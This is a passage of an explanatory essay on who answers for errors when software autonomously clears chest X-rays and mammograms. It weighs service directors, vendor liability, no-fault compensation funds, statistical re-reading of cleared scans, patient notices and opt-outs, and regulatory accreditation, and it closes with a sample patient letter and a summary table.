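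The simplest idea to copy, and perhaps the most useful, comes from Croatian laboratories, which can include the patient's diagnosis in their rules. A hospital could likewise hold back an all-clear whenever the request mentions weight loss or coughing up blood. A person would then read the smoker's X-ray, whatever score the software gave it. This fails if the general practitioner leaves the weight loss off the form, but the hospital could require the doctor to answer a few questions about symptoms before it accepts the request, much as the laboratory's computer requires the patient's age.

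Someone who answers for 80,000 reports a day cannot know anything about most of them. An American laboratory director may run five laboratories and need only visit each one every six months, so a hospital could easily appoint a director just to have someone else to blame. But a director controls which software is used, its threshold and the types of patient it may clear, whereas a radiologist who signs hundreds of all-clears in a shift controls very little. It is fair to hold the director responsible for those choices if the hospital also lets the director switch the software off, even when that makes the queue longer.

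### The company or a fund pays

A director can explain an error, but the patient may also need compensation. IDx, the American company that developed the retina software IDx-DR, accepted liability for its system's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance, as a doctor would. Its founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues argued in 2020 that clinicians should not bear full liability for a diagnosis they could not make themselves.

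The American Medical Association had taken a similar position in 2019. Its policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis, and must accept it through insurance and their agreements with users. This suits the Association's members, who would otherwise carry some of that liability. It is also sensible, because developers, unlike family doctors, can test and improve the software.

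A company's promise to pay for harm may still be worth little to the smoker. Abràmoff and his colleagues limited their promise to harm that occurred when the clinic used the system properly and for its approved purpose. If a company sold software for health checks and a hospital used it on someone with a cough and weight loss, the company could refuse to pay.

A company could accept all its legal liability for standalone software and still owe a harmed patient nothing, because patients in England usually have to prove carelessness. A better promise would say what triggers a payment. For example, the company might agree to pay if two out of three independent radiologists spotted the missed tumour on the original X-ray. The radiologists would have to see that X-ray mixed in with others, because a tumour is much easier to find when you know it is there.

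The hospital would need to write the contract so that patients could enforce this promise themselves, which English law allows. It would also need to plan for the company closing. Malpractice policies often cover only claims made while the policy is running, but a tumour missed in 2027 might not be discovered until 2030, by which time a small software company could have closed. The contract could require insurance that continues after the company stops trading.

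A public fund would avoid some of these problems. New Zealand's national scheme compensates people for treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation. One ground for compensation under Denmark's patient scheme is that an experienced specialist would have acted differently and so avoided the injury. If this test were applied to software, the smoker could receive compensation even if everyone who chose and ran the software had been careful, because an experienced radiologist would have seen the tumour.

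A levy on each all-clear could pay for such a fund. If the rate of harm matched that in Portsmouth's backlog, about 1 in 7,600 X-rays, and the average payment were £100,000 (an invented figure), the levy would be about £13 per X-ray. That might be more than it would have cost for a radiologist to read the X-ray. Charging each hospital according to its record of harm would give hospitals a reason to choose software carefully.

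The main worry about no-fault funds is that they pay patients without making anyone explain what happened or improve. New Zealand addresses this by having a separate body, the Health and Disability Commissioner, investigate complaints about care, so a patient can seek an explanation without going to court. A national fund would also receive claims from every hospital, so its staff could notice that the same software had missed the same kind of tumour in five of them. They would still have to work out how much of a patient's suffering came from the delay and how much from the cancer, which is often the hardest part of a court case too.

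### Watching the system

Monitoring is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it afterwards. ATMON, the safety system behind Vara's certificate for reporting mammograms, sets an operating point for each clinic, in effect the threshold below which the software may clear a mammogram. According to Vara, it then tracks changes in the clinic's mammography equipment, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, the number of cancers found and the number of women called back for tests. If these signals move outside set limits, radiologists at that clinic go back to reading every mammogram.

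Some of these signals can reveal trouble quickly. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a month and the software normally clears 60% of them. Chance would rarely move that share by more than three percentage points, so a jump to 66% after the clinic bought a new machine would stand out within a month. But the jump would not show whether the software was missing more cancers, because the clinic might have started seeing healthier women.

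The number of cancers found is closer to what matters, but a drop would take too long to detect to give much warning. In PRAIM, the rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the clinic would have to screen about 39,000 women, which would take more than three years.

However, Vara also sells the software that ATMON monitors, and neither of its announcements gives the limits at which a clinic returns to full reading. The screening programme could set these limits itself and publish how often clinics cross them.

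Finding radiologists to read the mammograms when a clinic returns to human reading is a harder problem. A programme that has reduced its staff because software clears most mammograms may not have enough radiologists left. If only one clinic had a problem, radiologists elsewhere could read its mammograms remotely. But if a faulty update affected every clinic on the same day, the programme would have to postpone screening or accept a backlog.

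### How many cleared scans must someone re-read?

The direct way to find misses is to have radiologists read a random sample of the scans the software has cleared. Nash and colleagues recommend this because autonomous reporting removes the usual check, in which hospitals look for discrepancies between reports. They think waiting for staff to report errors would be risky, since staff report few problems with medical devices.

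A small sample gives very little information about rare errors. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 thyroid results that had passed a laboratory's automatic checks, and found no errors. Even if 1 in 50 results had been wrong, there would have been about a 5% chance of finding none among 151.

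Suppose the software normally misses something important in 1 of every 1,000 scans it clears, and the hospital wants to know if that rate doubles. If radiologists re-read 1,000 cleared scans, they should find one miss on average at the normal rate and two at the doubled rate, but either count could easily occur by chance at either rate. If the hospital waited for four misses before raising the alarm, it would catch a doubling only about one time in seven.

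With 9,000 re-read scans, the expected numbers are 9 and 18, which are easier to tell apart. The hospital could raise the alarm at 15 misses. The Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance, gives the probabilities:

- If the rate is still 1 in 1,000, the chance of 15 or more misses is about 4%.
- If the rate has doubled to 2 in 1,000, the chance of 15 or more misses is about 79%.

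So the hospital needs to re-read about 9,000 cleared scans for a roughly four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling in the miss rate, or about 12,400 for a nine-in-ten chance. The number depends on how rare misses are, because a four-in-five chance requires enough scans to expect about nine misses. At 1 miss in 650, the rate of clinically significant disagreements in Birmingham, about 5,900 scans would be enough. In breast screening, where misses are much rarer, the number could be over 50,000.

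A single hospital cannot do this in a reasonable time. At Leiden, ChestLink could clear between 12 and 20 chest X-rays a day. Even if radiologists there re-read every one, they would need between 15 months and two years to reach 9,000, and re-reading them all would defeat the purpose of the software. But in the Moscow study, software classified about 315,000 examinations as normal, and 9,000 is less than 3% of those. Re-reading 9,000 at three to four minutes each would take between 450 and 600 hours.

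Hospitals that run the same version of the same software should therefore pool their results. But a pooled rate could hide a serious problem at one hospital, such as an old X-ray machine that produces poor images. Each hospital would still need the faster signals that ATMON uses, even though they measure misses only indirectly.

These sums also assume that the radiologists who re-read the scans catch every miss. If they caught only half, the hospital would need 18,000 scans. Radiologists are likely to miss more if they know the software has cleared a scan, so the hospital should mix these scans into their ordinary lists without marking them.

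Even perfect re-reading finds only what an expert can see on the image. Some missed cancers are discovered when the patient falls ill. England invites women for breast screening every three years, so nobody would have a full count of the cancers missed in January 2027 until 2030. By then the programme might have replaced the software several times.

Reviewing old scans is still worthwhile. England's breast screening programme already reviews the earlier mammograms of women who develop cancer between screenings. Whenever a patient is diagnosed with lung cancer, a hospital could similarly check whether software had cleared an earlier chest X-ray. If it had, a radiologist would read that X-ray and the hospital would tell the patient what it showed. Under such a rule, the smoker would not have to depend on luck, as Mr J did in Portsmouth, though the discovery would come too late to prevent the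 harm.

### Telling the patient

Patients cannot question a machine's all-clear if they think a radiologist wrote it. Nash and colleagues propose that hospitals label AI-generated reports, let patients opt out, and explain who is responsible for the diagnosis and how to get a radiologist's opinion. In the workflow they suggest, clinicians could also ask a radiologist to review an X-ray that the software had reported.

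An opt-out is only useful if the patient hears about it before the X-ray and the alternative is reasonably quick. Somebody with a cough and weight loss might well accept the machine's result to avoid the reporting backlog, which is hardly a free choice. The hospital should therefore queue patients who opt out by the urgency of their symptoms, and tell them how long they can expect to wait.

Managers may fear that so many people will ask for a radiologist that the software saves no time. In the King's College London survey, 36% of people always wanted a professional's review. If the same share of Leiden's patients opted out, the hospital would save between about 23 and 51 minutes a day instead of between 35 and 80. If one in ten patients asked for a human reading after an all-clear, radiologists would have one or two extra X-rays a day. Neither seems a good reason to refuse these requests.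 If almost everyone opted out, the hospital would learn that its patients did not want the service.

A stronger criticism of notices is that they leave patients to protect themselves. Confident, well-informed patients will ask for a radiologist, but others may not read the letter or may not want to seem difficult. Lung cancer is more common in poorer areas, so the patients who most need a second look may be the least likely to ask for one. The general practitioner should be able to ask on the patient's behalf. A hospital could also automatically send the X-ray to a radiologist if the patient comes back with the same symptoms.

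The label should say plainly that no person has looked at the image. "AI-assisted" would mislead many patients into thinking that a radiologist had used software. The label should also give a telephone number for someone who can open the X-ray. Patients should have easy routes to raise concerns about AI, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). A general complaints line would not be enough for someone who wants to know whether their lungs are clear.

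### Outside checks

A hospital that saves money by using the software should not be the only judge of whether the software is safe. The UK's National Commission on healthcare AI has recommended that the MHRA, which regulates medical devices, authorise new AI models in stages. The MHRA compares this to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would first work under close supervision, and its maker would receive fuller authorisation after the model had performed safely on real patients. HTN reports that the early stages could take place at hospitals that have shown they are ready for AI, with extra controls on risk.

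Software whose every scan is also read by a radiologist is like a learner driver with someone beside them who can take over. Success at that stage does not prove that it is safe to remove the radiologist. But radiologists could read less at each stage. They might begin by reading every cleared X-ray without knowing the software's result, then read a tenth of them, and finally only a random sample.

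The regulator would have to make the first stage long enough for radiologists to check enough of the X-rays that the software clears. To show with 95% confidence that it misses something important in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared X-rays, they would have to read about 3,000 and find no misses, or read more if they found one. Reading 3,000 would take Leiden five to eight months.

The Commission also wants manufacturers to report regularly on how their devices perform and the MHRA to have stronger powers, including fines. It wants the public to be able to look up a device's safety record, so the smoker's general practitioner could check whether other hospitals had reported missed tumours. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, which supported the Commission's research, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed. The NHS is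 short of the radiologists needed to re-read scans.

Since October 2024, UK radiation law has required hospitals to keep a list of the software that helps them interpret X-rays and CT scans, including the version in use. The Royal College of Radiologists advises them to check the software's results against laboratory findings or the patient's eventual outcome where possible, and to be especially alert after an update or a change of scanner. It also recommends tracking how often the software's readings differ from those of staff. When software reports scans autonomously, there is no human reading to compare, so a hospital following this guidance would need to have radiologists re-read a sample.

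The American College of Radiology announced on 1 December 2026 that it would accredit imaging facilities that use AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that ten pilot sites will start in early 2027. Assessors will look at how each facility chooses its software, tests it locally before use, trains staff and monitors performance. The programme builds on a professional standard that the College's council approved earlier in 2026.

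This kind of accreditation mainly checks whether a facility has good procedures. Portsmouth had audits and a risk register, and patients still came to harm. The College also represents radiologists, who would lose work if autonomous reporting spread, so its assessors might be stricter about removing radiologists than the evidence justifies.

Checking facilities' results could address both concerns better than checking their procedures. The American College of Radiology has a registry called Assess-AI, which its *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) describes as a way for practices to monitor and improve their AI. If many facilities contributed data, an assessor could compare the same software's error rates across them. The College could go further and copy the laboratories' proficiency tests, sending every facility the same unfamiliar X-rays and counting how many abnormal ones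 its software cleared. A facility that failed would have to return to full human reading until it fixed the problem.

### The smoker's letter

Under the strongest combination of these measures, the smoker's symptoms would stop the software from closing the case. A radiologist would read the X-ray if one could do so promptly. Suppose instead that the wait is several weeks, and that Parliament has changed the law so that a hospital may send out the software's result. A radiologist could still read the request, which takes seconds, and decide on the next test. The message "the system found nothing" might then become this letter:

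> Dear Sam Taylor,
>
> Computer software has read your chest X-ray of 4 March and did not find any of the problems it checks for. No person has looked at the image yet.
>
> A clear X-ray does not rule out lung cancer. Your GP told us that you smoke, have a cough and have lost weight. Dr Helen Price, a consultant radiologist, has read your GP's request and approved a CT scan. Your appointment is at 10.30 on 12 March. Please come even if you feel better. If you cough up blood before then, contact your GP or NHS 111 straight away.
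>
> We regularly check X-rays that the software has cleared. It misses something important in about 1 in 650 of them. The risk is probably higher for people with symptoms like yours.
>
> You or your GP can ask for a radiologist to read this X-ray. You do not have to give a reason, and we will send you both a signed report within five working days. You can also tell us not to rely on software alone for your future scans.
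>
> Dr Price is responsible for how we use the software. You can reach her team on the number at the top of this letter. If we find that the software missed something on your X-ray, we will tell you and explain what happened. If a competent radiologist would have seen it and the delay harmed you, you can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

If the software had missed a visible tumour, the CT scan would probably show it eight days after the X-ray, and the smoker might never need the promises in the last paragraph. The hospital would have to pay for the CT scan and the radiologist's time, but it would owe this patient the scan even if a radiologist had cleared the X-ray.

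The letter cannot say that anyone looked at the smoker's lungs and judged them clear. The table shows how far each measure covers the reporter's functions.

| Function | Service director | Company or fund pays | Monitoring and re-reading | Notice, opt-out and human reading on request | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the image | No, the software reads it | No | Only the scans in the sample | Yes, if somebody asks | No |
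| Relating it to the clinical question | Partly, by holding back patients with certain symptoms | No | No | Yes, if somebody asks | No |
| Adopting the judgement by name | For the service, not the single result | No | No | Yes, once a radiologist has read the scan | No |
| Being reachable for questions | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Correcting and disclosing errors | Yes, once somebody finds them | No | Finds some errors, but somebody must tell the patient | Partly, if the patient raises a concern | Partly, by making hospitals and companies report problems |
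| Being open to discipline and suit | Discipline for running the service badly | Compensation only | No | Yes, for a radiologist who reads the scan | Fines for companies, loss of accreditation for facilities |
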